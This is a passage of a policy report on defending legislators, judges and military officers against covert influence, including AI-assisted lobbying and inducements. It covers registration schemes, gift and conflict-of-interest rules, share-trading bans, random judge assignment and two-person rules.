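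| What a person must register | Work to influence officials or the public on policy, public relations, handling money, and representing the principal before officials | Lobbying, public communications and payments meant to influence politics or government | Contacts with politicians and senior officials, unattributed public messages, and payments meant to influence politics; a wider range of activities in the stricter tier |
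| Deadline | 10 days | 14 days | 28 days, or 10 in the stricter tier |

FARA has the widest definition, but its exemptions narrow it considerably. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, someone who works for a foreign company can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. People who work for a foreign government or party do not have that option. FARA requires registrants to report their contacts with officials in much more detail than the Lobbying Disclosure Act does.

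Broad definitions can fill a register with harmless entries. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, registered interviews with the BBC and Radio New Zealand under the country's foreign influence transparency scheme because both are publicly funded foreign broadcasters. In 2024 a parliamentary committee found significant flaws in the scheme's design and operation.

Britain defined its ordinary political influence tier more narrowly. It covers only work that a foreign power directs and leaves out private foreign companies. The stricter "enhanced" tier applies to specified states and the bodies they control. According to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, all those specified so far are Russian or Iranian. People who work for the Chinese government therefore must register only their political influence activities.

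The British scheme also reveals little about individual approaches. A person registers the arrangement with the foreign power rather than each activity under it (DLA Piper, 2026), so one entry could cover a single letter to the senator or thousands of AI-written messages to every legislator. Even the shortest deadline in the three schemes would be too long to help the colonel, who expects his order within days.

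### The British register's first months

The public register of Britain's foreign influence registration scheme held 11 entries on March 5, 2026, eight months after the scheme began. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) gave the figure in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, an answer to a parliamentary question, but would not say how many other registrations existed. The government publishes registrations in the enhanced tier only if they involve political influence, and it can withhold others for safety or national security.

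The Home Office's *Impact assessment* (2023) had forecast between 1 and 25 registrations a year in the political influence tier, with the midpoint, 13, as its central estimate. Officials reached the range by counting how many American and Australian registrations would have qualified under the British rules. They found two in Australia since 2019, or about one a year after rounding up, and up to 2,146 in the United States since 1938, or about 25 a year.

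Eleven entries in eight months is close to the central estimate, but the count is probably low unless many entries are unpublished. The Home Office expected far more registrations in the first year than later, and people with existing arrangements had to register as well. The low count might mean that few foreign powers use people in Britain to influence politics, or that the people they do use are ignoring the scheme.

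A fuller comparison needs the scheme's first annual report, which the government promised to publish as soon as practicable after June 30, 2026. The report is meant to give the number of registrations in both tiers and the number of people charged and convicted. When an MP asked in April 2026 about prosecutions, Jarvis gave no figure and referred to the forthcoming report.

Canada has even less experience. The Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities* began taking registrations on August 4, 2026, and people with older arrangements had until early October to file. Anton Boegman, the commissioner in charge, told a parliamentary committee that it was too early to judge compliance (Bronskill, 2026, *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows*).

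### The American retreat from prosecution

A register depends on the threat of punishment, since a sender who wants to stay hidden has no other reason to sign up. The United States weakened that threat in 2025. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) calls the reduced emphasis on FARA enforcement the theme of that year. In February, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct similar to "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", and otherwise to focus on civil enforcement and guidance.

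Bondi's memo gave the risk of "weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion as one reason for disbanding the task force. This concern has some merit, because FARA covers so many activities that prosecutors could choose targets for political reasons, and a charity with foreign donors may not know whether it has to register.

Civil enforcement is a weak substitute, however. The Justice Department can ask a court to order someone to register, but in *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024) a federal appeals court held that it cannot do so once the relationship with the foreign principal has ended. The casino owner Steve Wynn had allegedly lobbied President Trump for the Chinese government in 2017, which he denied. The court did not decide whether he had, because any such work had stopped years before. A person who secretly lobbied the senator for a foreign government could therefore avoid a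 civil order by stopping before anyone found out, and under Bondi's policy would probably not face criminal charges either.

### When an AI agent does the lobbying

These laws were written for human lobbyists. Suppose a security company that would profit from the emergency-powers bill uses an AI agent to win votes for it. Over three months, the agent sends 5,000 individually written emails to senators' offices. The emails are probably lobbying contacts under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, because the definition includes electronic communications and does not require a human author. Whether an email qualifies depends on its recipient, its subject and whose interests it serves.

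The company might still not have to register. An organisation has to register only if it has at least one lobbyist. A lobbyist must be an "individual", which courts would almost certainly take to mean a human being. The employee who supervises the agent could qualify, but not if she spends only three hours of a 40-hour week on this work, which is well below the 20% threshold. People writing the same messages at ten minutes per email would have needed more than 800 hours, which is more than one full-time job. A threshold meant to spare people who lobby only occasionally could therefore exempt a very large campaign.

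Congress could close this gap by basing the registration threshold on the number of contacts as well as the hours spent on them. It could also state that an AI agent's messages count as those of the person or organisation using it. The company that built the underlying AI model should not have to register because a customer used it to lobby, any more than a telephone company should.

The gap in the foreign influence laws is harder to close. A consultancy in Washington that runs an AI agent for a foreign ministry must register under FARA because it is acting for a foreign principal. But FARA applies to agents who act within the United States, and if the ministry runs the software itself from its own capital, there may be no such agent. The recruitment emails from the supposed Nimbus Hub Consulting, which OpenAI traced to users probably in China, may be an example.

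Britain's scheme has a similar weakness. It covers people directed by a foreign power but exempts that power's own employees when they act in an official capacity. The exemption makes sense for a diplomat who says whom she represents, but it was not designed for an official who poses as a hundred invented British voters from abroad. Even without the exemption, British police would have little chance of arresting him. Foreign governments used to need local people who knew whom to approach and how to sound convincing. AI can do much of that work, so governments have less need of the people these laws can punish.

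The law is also unclear about AI agents that lobby without being told to. The American office of a foreign state-owned firm might instruct an agent to get a delayed permit approved, and the agent might write to a senator unprompted. FARA covers work done at a foreign principal's "order, request, direction, or control", and a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, but the firm never asked for the letter. Lawmakers should make organisations responsible for any approach by their agents that they could reasonably have foreseen. Otherwise, organisations could avoid registration by keeping their instructions vague.

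### Whether registers reach covert senders

According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *While still onerous, timely interventions have led to dramatically improved legislation* (2023), the original proposal for the British scheme was likely to be ineffective against covert influence and could have led to criminal penalties for charities, academics and businesses that acted openly. Parliament narrowed the scheme before passing it, which reduced the burden on those acting openly but did not make covert actors more likely to register. Jarvis told Parliament in March 2026 that the scheme "does not regulate the activity of foreign actors".

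The government's best argument for the scheme is that it creates a crime that is easier to prove than espionage or foreign interference. To convict someone of those offences, prosecutors may have to reveal secret intelligence in court. The Home Office expects they could often prove a failure to register under the enhanced tier with less sensitive evidence, and perhaps intervene before any damage occurs. This could work against a paid intermediary in London, but only if investigators find the intermediary first.

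A register adds little when the conduct is already a serious crime. In November 2025 a court sentenced Nathan Gill, a British former member of the European Parliament, to ten and a half years in prison for taking bribes to make statements favourable to Russia. The British government said the case had exposed vulnerabilities in the political system, in a statement introducing the *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference* (Reed, 2026). The British register did not yet exist when Gill took the money, but a registration offence would hardly have deterred anyone willing to risk a bribery conviction. The offence carries at most five years in prison, even in the stricter tier that covers Russia.

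Registers matter more when hidden influence would otherwise be legal. A consultant who briefs a senator on an emergency bill without mentioning that a foreign government pays him may have committed no crime other than failing to register. If he has a career and reputation in the senator's country, the duty to register gives him a good reason to be honest.

Officials can make registers more useful by refusing to meet lobbyists who have not registered. European commissioners have followed this rule since 2014, and Porche recommends it for members of the European Parliament. Under this rule, a fake consultancy would have to file false information in public, where others could check it, or go without the meeting. But a legislator has to make an exception for her own constituents, and a covert sender can easily use an AI system to pose as one.

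## Gifts, financial interests and other inducements

A lobbying register can show who approached a legislator, but not whether she stood to gain by agreeing. Separate rules on gifts and financial interests address that, and also cover judges and military officers. Lawmakers designed these rules mainly for money, property and jobs, but AI makes it easier for a sender to work out what a particular official wants, which may be something else.

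### Conflicts of interest and bribes

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which someone's professional duties diverge from their personal interests, or two duties clash. A conflict is a risk to judgement, so it can exist even if nobody has done anything wrong. If the senator in the emergency-powers case owns shares in the security company that would profit from the bill, she has a conflict even if she ignores the shares when she votes.

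Under US federal law, an official takes a bribe if she corruptly seeks or accepts something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. A company would be bribing a senator if it gave her shares in exchange for her vote.

A reward given after the decision, with no earlier agreement, falls between the two. Federal law forbids federal officials to accept such rewards, but in *Snyder v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the main federal bribery law for state and local officials does not cover rewards of this kind. If the judge in the licence case sat in an American state court, the rival broadcaster could avoid that law by offering its lecture series only after she had ruled, although state law might still forbid it.

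Conflict-of-interest rules are useful because prosecutors often cannot prove a bargain, and because an official may be biased without knowing it. Cain cites research suggesting that conflicts distort advice more often through unconscious motives than through deliberate dishonesty. The senator could therefore sincerely deny that her shares had affected her vote.

### Four tools and how the United States uses them

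Governments mainly use four tools against conflicts of interest. Disclosure rules require officials to report their income, assets and gifts. Gift limits cap what they may accept. Divestment means selling an asset that creates a conflict. A cooling-off period restricts the work that former officials may do for a time after they leave office, which makes a promised job less valuable to both the official and the employer.

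The American rules vary widely between the three branches of government. In outline, and leaving out many exceptions, they are as follows.

| | Executive officials | Federal judges | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Senior officials file public annual reports and report share trades | Public annual reports and, since a 2022 law, reports of share trades | Public annual reports and reports of share trades |
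| Gifts | Up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from one source that has business with the agency | None from people with business before the court | Under $50 at a time and $100 a year from one source, but nothing from lobbyists or organisations that employ them |
| Conflicting assets | Must stay out of matters that affect their own finances, or sell; the president and vice-president are exempt | Must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a party | May keep the assets and vote on bills that affect them |
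| Later work | Lifetime ban on representing others in specific matters they handled; further limits of one or two years for senior officials | No cooling-off period in federal statute | No lobbying of Congress for two years (senators) or one year (House members) |

The colonel is a commissioned officer, so the executive branch rules apply to him. Officers must file public financial disclosures only from the rank of brigadier general up, so he would at most have to file a confidential report.

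Of the three groups, members of Congress have the loosest rules on conflicting assets, and there is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. Another judge can take over a case, but nobody can replace a senator for one vote, so her state would lose part of its representation if she withdrew. Most large bills also affect some members' finances. But because legislators cannot easily step aside, divestment is more important for them.

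A former senator may not lobby Congress during a two-year cooling-off period, but she can advise a firm's lobbyists from her first day out of office. A sender can therefore still promise a sitting senator a well-paid job, as long as someone else does the lobbying for those two years.

### The dispute over share trading

The STOCK Act of 2012 made clear that insider trading law applies to members of Congress. Members must also report a share trade within 30 days of being notified of it and within 45 days of the trade, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). The usual penalty for a late report is $200. A member could buy shares, vote on a bill that raised their value and report the purchase weeks later without breaking the disclosure rule.

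In July 2026 the House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act by 232 votes to 198, with 13 Democrats in favour, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress* (2026). The bill would have stopped members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual shares. They could have kept shares they already owned and sold them after seven to 14 days' public notice. The penalty would have been $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was greater, plus any profit.

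Roll Call's *Lawmakers' stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that a motion to take up the bill failed 53 to 47 on September 30 because it needed 60 votes. Democrats blocked it largely because House Republicans had added an unrelated voter photo ID requirement.

Republicans revived the trading limits in early December but withdrew a planned vote when some of their own members said the bill was too weak. On December 4 they released a version that also covers the president, the vice-president and the Supreme Court, and planned a House vote for the following week. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, promised that House Democrats would then pass a comprehensive ban.

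The main disagreement is over divestment. Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, contrasts the Republican bill with the Restore Trust in Congress Act, a bipartisan proposal that would make lawmakers sell their individual shares. The bipartisan proposal never received a committee hearing. In 2025 a Senate committee approved a ban on owning shares as well as trading them, but the full Senate has not voted on it.

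A ban on buying would let the senator keep her existing shares in the security company, so her conflict would remain. Requiring her to sell them would remove it, but a forced sale can bring a large tax bill and might discourage some people from running for office. Executive officials who must sell can already defer the tax, and Congress could offer its members the same terms.

### Small gifts can create a sense of debt

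Gift limits rest on the assumption that small gifts do little harm. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) tested this in *You Owe Me* with 356 students in Munich. One student, the decision-maker, chose between two products on behalf of another student, the client. The products were lotteries that paid the client, and the decision-maker earned 20 tokens whichever she chose. Before the two producers knew how good their products were, one of them could send the decision-maker a gift worth two tokens.

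The students were anonymous and changed partners every round. Producers never learned which product the decision-makers had picked, so decision-makers could not expect a reward for returning the favour. Even so, they chose the giver's product 67.9% of the time, compared with 34.2% in a version of the game without gifts. When a producer could have sent a gift but kept it, decision-makers chose that producer's product only 21.2% of the time. When the giver's product was clearly worse, almost half of decision-makers still chose it, compared with fewer than 10% in the version without gifts.

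The decision-makers knew the gift was meant to influence them. When asked afterwards, they estimated quite accurately how often they had chosen what the client wanted, but they thought other decision-makers had been more swayed than they were.

Telling the client about the gift and the choice, a common remedy, had almost no effect. The results also count against limits on gift size, another common remedy, because the smaller gift was more effective. Tripling it lowered the giver's success rate to 50%, perhaps because recipients expected a larger gift and so felt less grateful for it.

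The published version of the study included 740 students, according to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017). Schmidt concluded that some fields should abolish gifts. The experiment probably overstates the effect on officials, because the students didn't have to worry about careers, voters or prosecutors. But it gives some support to a complete ban, like the one on gifts from lobbyists to members of Congress, and casts doubt on the $20 allowance for executive officials. An AI system could help a sender find a different $15 gift that each of a hundred officials would like.

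### What disclosure achieves

*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) is the widest comparison of disclosure rules and covers members of parliament in 175 countries. The researchers collected the laws in force in 2008 and tried to get completed forms for five members in each country with public disclosure. In 109 countries, members had to disclose their finances or business interests, but the researchers could obtain completed forms in only 55 countries, including four where disclosure was voluntary.

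The researchers compared these practices with five measures of the quality of government, including perceived corruption, and adjusted for income and democracy. Countries that made disclosures public generally had better governments, but those that only required members to disclose did not, and they scored worse on corruption. Disclosure of where members' money came from was more consistently associated with good government than disclosure of how much they had.

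Djankov and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. Corruption may lead a country to adopt disclosure rules, and a country with honest politicians may find it easier to publish their finances. The link with perceived corruption weakened when the researchers adjusted for press freedom and fuel exports, although it held among the more democratic countries.

Laboratory evidence is less favourable to disclosure. In the coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, and disclosing this incentive raised their average suggestion to about $24.

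The researchers give two explanations for the increase. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel free to be selfish once they have warned people. If the second explanation applies to legislators, the senator might feel more comfortable voting for the security company once she had declared her shares.

Later experiments have produced mixed results on how serious the problem is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some studies found less harm when there was feedback or a threat of punishment. They are sceptical of these favourable results, arguing that the experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Legislators, however, face elections and a press that can compare their votes with their declarations, which may help explain why public disclosure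 looks better in cross-country comparisons than in the laboratory.

### The Menendez case

In 2024 a jury found that Bob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat who had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had sold his influence for bribes that included cash, gold bars and a luxury car. He is serving an 11-year sentence. In September 2026 his lawyers asked an appeals court for a new trial, arguing in part that the Constitution's speech or debate clause protected his actions (Warren, 2026, *Ex-NJ Sen. Bob Menendez trying to get his 'gold bars' corruption conviction tossed*). The clause limits prosecutors' use of a member's legislative acts as evidence, so a bargain over a vote can be especially hard to prove.

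Menendez had to file financial disclosures every year, but the system relied on him to report what he received. FBI agents searched his home in June 2022 and found more than $480,000 in cash, some of it stuffed into envelopes and clothing. That year he amended an earlier disclosure to add gold bullion belonging to his wife. The entry listed a range of values but not who had supplied the gold.

An asset declaration cannot reveal a hidden bribe, but it can make the money harder to explain once someone finds it. Djankov and colleagues describe how Argentina's economy minister, Felisa Miceli, resigned after $80,000 in cash turned up in her office bathroom and she could not reconcile it with her declaration. A drawback of making declarations public is that they give information about officials' finances to people who want to influence them.

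### Five tailored inducements

Suppose the security company uses AI to study the senator's family and learns that her adult son has been out of work for a year. A month before the vote, the company offers him a real job at a normal salary. If she promises her vote in return, this is bribery, because bribery law also covers benefits given to someone other than the official. If nobody mentions the vote, probably none of the American rules apply. Her disclosures cover her spouse and dependent children but not an adult son, and a fairly paid job is hard to classify as a gift.

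A job for a relative can sway an official. Darleen Druyun, who oversaw weapons purchases for the US Air Force, admitted in 2004 that she had favoured Boeing partly because it had employed her daughter and future son-in-law. She went to prison for negotiating her own job with the company while still handling its contracts.

The company might instead send the senator a profitable share tip. If the tip comes from someone who improperly leaked corporate secrets, trading on it may be illegal. But an AI system might produce an equally valuable forecast from public data, and she could legally trade on that. Her disclosure would eventually show the trade but not who suggested it. A ban on buying shares would make the tip useless to her, unless it concerned an asset the ban did not cover.

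A cryptocurrency payment to the judge in the licence case would be a bribe or a forbidden gift, just like cash. It would be difficult to find, but investigators who linked a digital wallet to her could often trace it, because most cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of transactions. Even an honest judge is at risk, because a sender who knows her wallet address could deposit money she never asked for and later threaten to expose it. Her best defence is to report the deposit as soon as she notices it.

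An inducement may also appeal to vanity. Suppose the judge's old speeches suggest that she has always wanted recognition as a scholar, and a foundation secretly funded by the rival broadcaster invites her to give a prestigious unpaid lecture. Gift rules cover her flights and hotel, but not the honour. The rules for executive officials are stricter and generally bar awards from anyone with a substantial stake in the official's work. Even a rule like that would help only if the judge knew who funded the foundation. She could protect herself by declining new honours until she has ruled.

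Companionship is the hardest inducement for gift rules to address. An AI persona posing as a woman in another city might talk every night for weeks to a colonel who has recently separated from his wife, without ever sending him money or asking for any. Gift rules generally cover only things with monetary value. They also make exceptions for gifts from personal friends, and the persona appears to be one.

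Bribery law is broader. In *United States v. Moore* (2008), a case against prison guards, a federal appeals court held that sex could count as a thing of value. The law might therefore apply if the persona offered affection in return for clearing the square. A patient sender would avoid such an offer and have the persona say, on the night before the order, how much it admires officers who restore calm. The students in Munich felt indebted to a stranger for two tokens, so the colonel may well feel indebted to a friend, though the experiment tested only gifts of money. Requiring officers to report close online friends they have never met might expose the persona in time, but it would also intrude on many innocent friendships.

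## Group decisions, random assignment and two-person rules

Rules on gifts and money will always miss some attempts at influence, and an AI persona that offers only friendship may never break a rule. Governments can also arrange decisions so that swaying one person achieves little. A group can decide by majority, a court can assign judges at random, or the military can require a second officer to consent to an order. Simple probability shows how much protection each arrangement gives and when it fails.

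### Why a group is harder to sway

Suppose a sender has probability p of swaying any one judge towards the wrong decision, and that swaying one judge doesn't change the chance of swaying another. To win a majority on a panel of three, the sender must sway at least two. The chance of swaying two particular judges but not the third is p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and the chance of swaying all three judges is p³, so the total risk is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is 0.1, the sender has a 10% chance of swaying a lone judge but only a 2.8% chance of swaying a majority of the panel.

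For a group of n members in which m votes make a majority, the risk is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding the terms from k = m to k = n

This is the binomial formula, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With nine judges and p at 0.1, it gives a risk of about 0.09%.

| | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of swaying each judge | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
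| 20% chance of swaying each judge | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 60% chance of swaying each judge | 60% | 64.8% | 73% |
| 10% chance for each judge, plus a 5% chance that one cause sways them all | 14.5% | 7.7% | 5.1% |

The Marquis de Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to argue that large groups make better decisions than small ones, as long as each member is more likely to be right than wrong. When members are more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse. If a forgery would fool 60% of judges, a court of nine will fall for it more often than a single judge would.

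AI could weaken the protection that group decisions provide in two ways. First, it reduces the effort needed to target a whole group. A sender with the resources to study only one judge had little reason to try to sway a court of nine, but an AI system can profile all nine. The table already assumes that the sender approaches everyone, so its figures show the protection that remains when effort is no longer a limit.

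AI could also make each approach more likely to succeed. If p rises from 10% to 20%, the risk for a lone judge doubles, but the risk for a court of nine rises about 22-fold. Nobody has measured p for real judges, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a group's advantage can shrink.

### Shared causes and pivotal members

The formula assumes that the sender has to sway each member separately. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that something misleads every judge at once, such as a fault in an AI assistant they all use or a clerk who briefs the whole court. The total risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × P, so adding judges cannot bring it below 5%.

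Beyond a certain size, a court therefore gains more from separate sources of information than from extra members. In the example, expanding a panel from three judges to nine lowers the overall risk from 7.7% to 5.1%. Keeping three judges but halving the shared risk to 2.5% lowers the overall risk to 5.2%.

A group also loses its advantage when most of its members have already made up their minds. If eight of nine members are split four to four, the ninth member's vote settles the outcome. The sender needs to influence only that member, so the risk is 10% again.

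The senator in the emergency-powers case is in this position, as Joe Manchin was in December 2021. Manchin, a Democrat in an evenly divided US Senate, stopped his party's main spending bill by saying on television that he would not vote for it.

A sender has to identify the pivotal member before it can target her. This used to take people who knew the legislature well, but much of it could be done by a program that tracks members' public statements, as Caucus Pulse did for House Democrats. The risk falls if more members stay undecided. With three members for a bill, three against and three undecided, the sender needs to win over two of the three undecided members, so the risk is 2.8%. Secret ballots would make the pivotal member harder to identify, but would also hide her vote from the public.

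### How judges change one another's votes

Members of a real group also influence one another. American federal appeals courts usually decide cases in three-judge panels drawn more or less at random, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues.

In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997), Revesz studied environmental cases at the federal appeals court in Washington. He found that the ideology of a judge's two colleagues predicted her vote better than her own ideology did. When companies challenged a regulation, panels with a majority of Republican appointees ruled against the agency more than half the time, compared with less than 15% of the time for panels with a majority of Democratic appointees.

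Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, extended the work to 4,958 published decisions on contested subjects such as sex discrimination and campaign finance. They classed each of the 14,874 votes as liberal or conservative. In areas where the two parties' appointees differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 30% of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees and 44% of the time when sitting with two Democratic appointees. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 45% of the time with two Republican appointees and 63% of the time with two other Democratic appointees. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees therefore cast liberal votes about as often as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees.

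The researchers also used the binomial formula to check whether the judges voted independently. In areas where the make-up of the panel mattered, they put the chance of a liberal vote at 34% for a Republican appointee and 50% for a Democratic appointee. If the judges had voted independently, all-Democratic panels would have reached liberal results 23 percentage points more often than all-Republican ones, but the actual gap was 35 points.

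*The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) found smaller differences across a much broader set of about 670,000 cases. Panels of three Republican appointees sided with the seemingly weaker party, such as an individual suing a company, 15% of the time. The share was 16% with one Democratic appointee, 17% with two and 20% with three. About 97% of the decisions were unanimous, but even these varied with who sat on the panel. A unanimous ruling is therefore weak evidence that each judge would have reached the same result alone.

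A judge may go along with her colleagues because their arguments persuade her or because a dissent takes work and rarely changes the result. Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, found that the leanings of the wider court also affect how judges vote, so discussion among the three judges on a panel cannot fully explain their votes. Strong convictions seem to protect judges from this influence. Sunstein and his coauthors found no effect of colleagues on votes in cases about abortion or the death penalty, although the two parties' appointees voted differently.

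These studies measured political leanings, so they can only suggest what would happen if a sender bribed or deceived one member of a panel. That member might win over a colleague, or an honest colleague might win her back. Suppose a lone swayed judge has a one-in-four chance of winning over a colleague, and a lone honest judge has the same chance of winning one back. With p at 0.1, the panel's risk rises from 2.8% to 8.2%. This is because the sender is nine times as likely to sway exactly one judge as exactly two, so a lone swayed judge is far more likely than a lone honest one.

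The one-in-four figure may be too high, since lone judges tend to give way to their colleagues. The calculation also leaves out a lone honest judge's power to publish a dissent explaining what her colleagues got wrong. The prospect of such a dissent may restrain them.

### Choosing the judge by lot

Random assignment protects a court against a sender who has won over one of its judges in advance. If the rival broadcaster in the licence case has spent years cultivating one judge on a court of 20, that judge has only a 5% chance of getting the case. But it gives no protection once the court has named the judge, because the broadcaster then knows whom to study and has six weeks to do it.

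Some courts shorten this period. The federal appeals court where Duncan sat tells lawyers who their three judges are only on the morning of the hearing, which may be why three lawyers discussed their case in front of her in a hotel lift. A trial judge manages the case from the start, so she cannot stay anonymous for that long.

AI also makes naming judges late less useful, since a sender can profile all 20 judges beforehand and prepare a brief for each. Late naming still helps against expensive inducements, because few senders would fund a lecture series for 20 judges in the hope of reaching one.

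### American courts with only one judge

Random assignment is useless if only one judge is eligible for a case. Most of the 94 US federal trial courts assign cases at random, but some give each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it. If that division has only one judge, a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there, as U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains.

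By 2021 about a quarter of American patent suits were before one judge in Waco, Texas. The state's attorney general and conservative activists also filed dozens of challenges to Biden administration policies in Texas court divisions with only one or a few judges. Amarillo, where Matthew Kacsmaryk was the only judge, was a favourite, according to Civicas' *Federal courts move against judge shopping*.

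Choosing a sympathetic judge is different from corrupting one, and these plaintiffs broke no rule by filing where they did. But the practice removes the main benefit of random assignment, because a sender could spend years cultivating the only judge in a division, knowing that it could bring its case there whenever it was ready.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, said that suits seeking to block or compel state or federal government action should go to a judge drawn at random from the whole district. The policy excludes criminal and bankruptcy cases, according to the ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. In its guidance, the conference acknowledged that trial courts have discretion over how they assign cases. Within weeks the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, wrote that his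 court would not change how it assigned cases.

Even when a court assigns judges at random, a plaintiff who dislikes the result may try again with a new suit. In 2023 three federal judges found that 11 lawyers challenging an Alabama law had tried to get around random assignment, after the lawyers' side dropped two suits and others brought a new one elsewhere. If one judge in 12 favours a plaintiff, a single suit has an 8% chance of going to that judge, but with ten suits the chance that at least one does is 58%. AI makes it easy to draft ten versions of a suit for ten different plaintiffs. A court can remove most of the advantage by assigning all suits over the same dispute to the judge who got the first one.

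### Poland's allocation software

A plaintiff can see when an American court division has only one judge, but a lottery run by software is harder to check. In January 2018, Poland's ordinary courts began using a program from the justice ministry to assign cases to judges. The government has an interest in many of those cases, so it was in effect running the lottery that chose judges for its own disputes.

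At first the ministry kept the method secret. A court supported it, reasoning that disclosure might let outsiders interfere with the draw, according to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. The Moje Państwo Foundation, a civic group, litigated for four years before a higher court ruled that a step-by-step description of the algorithm was public information. The ministry then published 46 pages, according to the foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). The ruling did not settle whether the source code was also public.

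Jan Żankowski, an engineer who read the document for the foundation, argued that even publishing the source code would not be enough, because the ministry might run a slightly different version, or someone might repeat a draw until they got the judge they wanted. He wanted the ministry to publish the inputs, such as the list of available judges, and to take its random numbers from a public source, such as national lottery results.

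Anyone could then repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same judge. This would also address the worry about outside interference, because knowing the method is little help to a sender if the random number does not exist until the court has registered the case and fixed the list of judges.

Hidden changes to code are a realistic danger, even from insiders responsible for security. Eddie Tipton, the head of information security at an association of American state lotteries, added code to the lottery machines that let him predict the winning numbers on certain dates. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to charges over a scheme to rig the draws.

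Most of the evidence from Poland is of errors. In a letter to parliament, Dariusz Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, wrote that serious faults had significantly affected how cases were assigned in the system's first year. He listed nine less serious faults found since December 2023. One would have let court staff reduce a three-judge panel to a single judge by following a particular sequence of steps. The contractor discovered the fault in testing, and the ministry knew of no court where this had happened. The ministry ordered a security audit that included the source code.

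The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, made a more serious allegation about the system he had inherited. Citing IT specialists, he said that one person in the ministry could decide which judge got which case (300Polityka, *Żurek*, 2025). His claim concerns what the software allowed, and does not show that anyone used it that way.

Żurek's own reform is also in dispute. Since November 2025, courts have no longer had to draw all three judges on a panel at random. They can draw just the reporting judge, who leads the case, and have the head of the division name the other two. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) describes this as a discretionary power to choose a majority of the panel. Myrcha (2026), another deputy justice minister, said in reply to a similar complaint that the division head must follow objective rules set by the court's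 president. The ministry said the change was needed because drawing whole panels made hearings hard to schedule.

The Polish Ministry of Justice gives the example of assigning judges from an alphabetical list in the order that cases arrive, and reports almost no complaints after a year. A fixed list limits favouritism, but it is predictable. Someone who knows the list and can time when a case is filed may be able to work out two of the three judges, which is enough for a majority. The court could prevent this by starting from a random place on the list for each case.

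A random draw can also be fair when the decision that led to it was improper. In *Rowicz*, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the management body of a Warsaw court had removed a judge from her cases, allegedly without legal grounds, and software had then drawn a replacement. In March 2026 Advocate General Dean Spielmann, an adviser to the EU court, proposed that EU law should allow random assignment by software if there are safeguards against interference, but should forbid court managers to take cases away from a judge without fixed criteria and stated reasons. His opinion does not bind the court, which had not yet ruled when EU Law Radar described the case in *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*.

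People who assign cases by hand can bias a panel. In 1963 Ben Cameron, a judge on the federal appeals court that covered much of the American South, accused his chief judge of steering civil rights cases to panels sympathetic to desegregation. Many people would now approve of those panels' rulings, but a segregationist chief judge could have used the same power to block them.

### Two-person rules and vetoes

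A two-person rule requires two people to act together, so either of them can stop the action. The American military uses one for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present for any work on a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a land-based missile, two officers in an underground control centre check the order against secret codes and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second control centre normally has to do the same.

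The two-person rule does not cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the US president can make alone. Launch officers confirm that the order is genuine but are not asked to judge whether it is wise. The rule therefore protects against a rogue or deceived officer, but not against influence on the president.

The second person's veto can matter a great deal. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface. According to later accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Historians dispute the details of these accounts.

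But a veto also makes obstruction easier. If a sender has a 10% chance of swaying each of two officers, the chance of getting both to take a wrongful action is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A sender who wants to stop a proper action needs to sway only one of them, and the chance of swaying at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. This is a reasonable trade-off for nuclear weapons because an unauthorised launch would be catastrophic. The military also has many launch crews, so one officer's refusal would not stop a launch ordered by the president.

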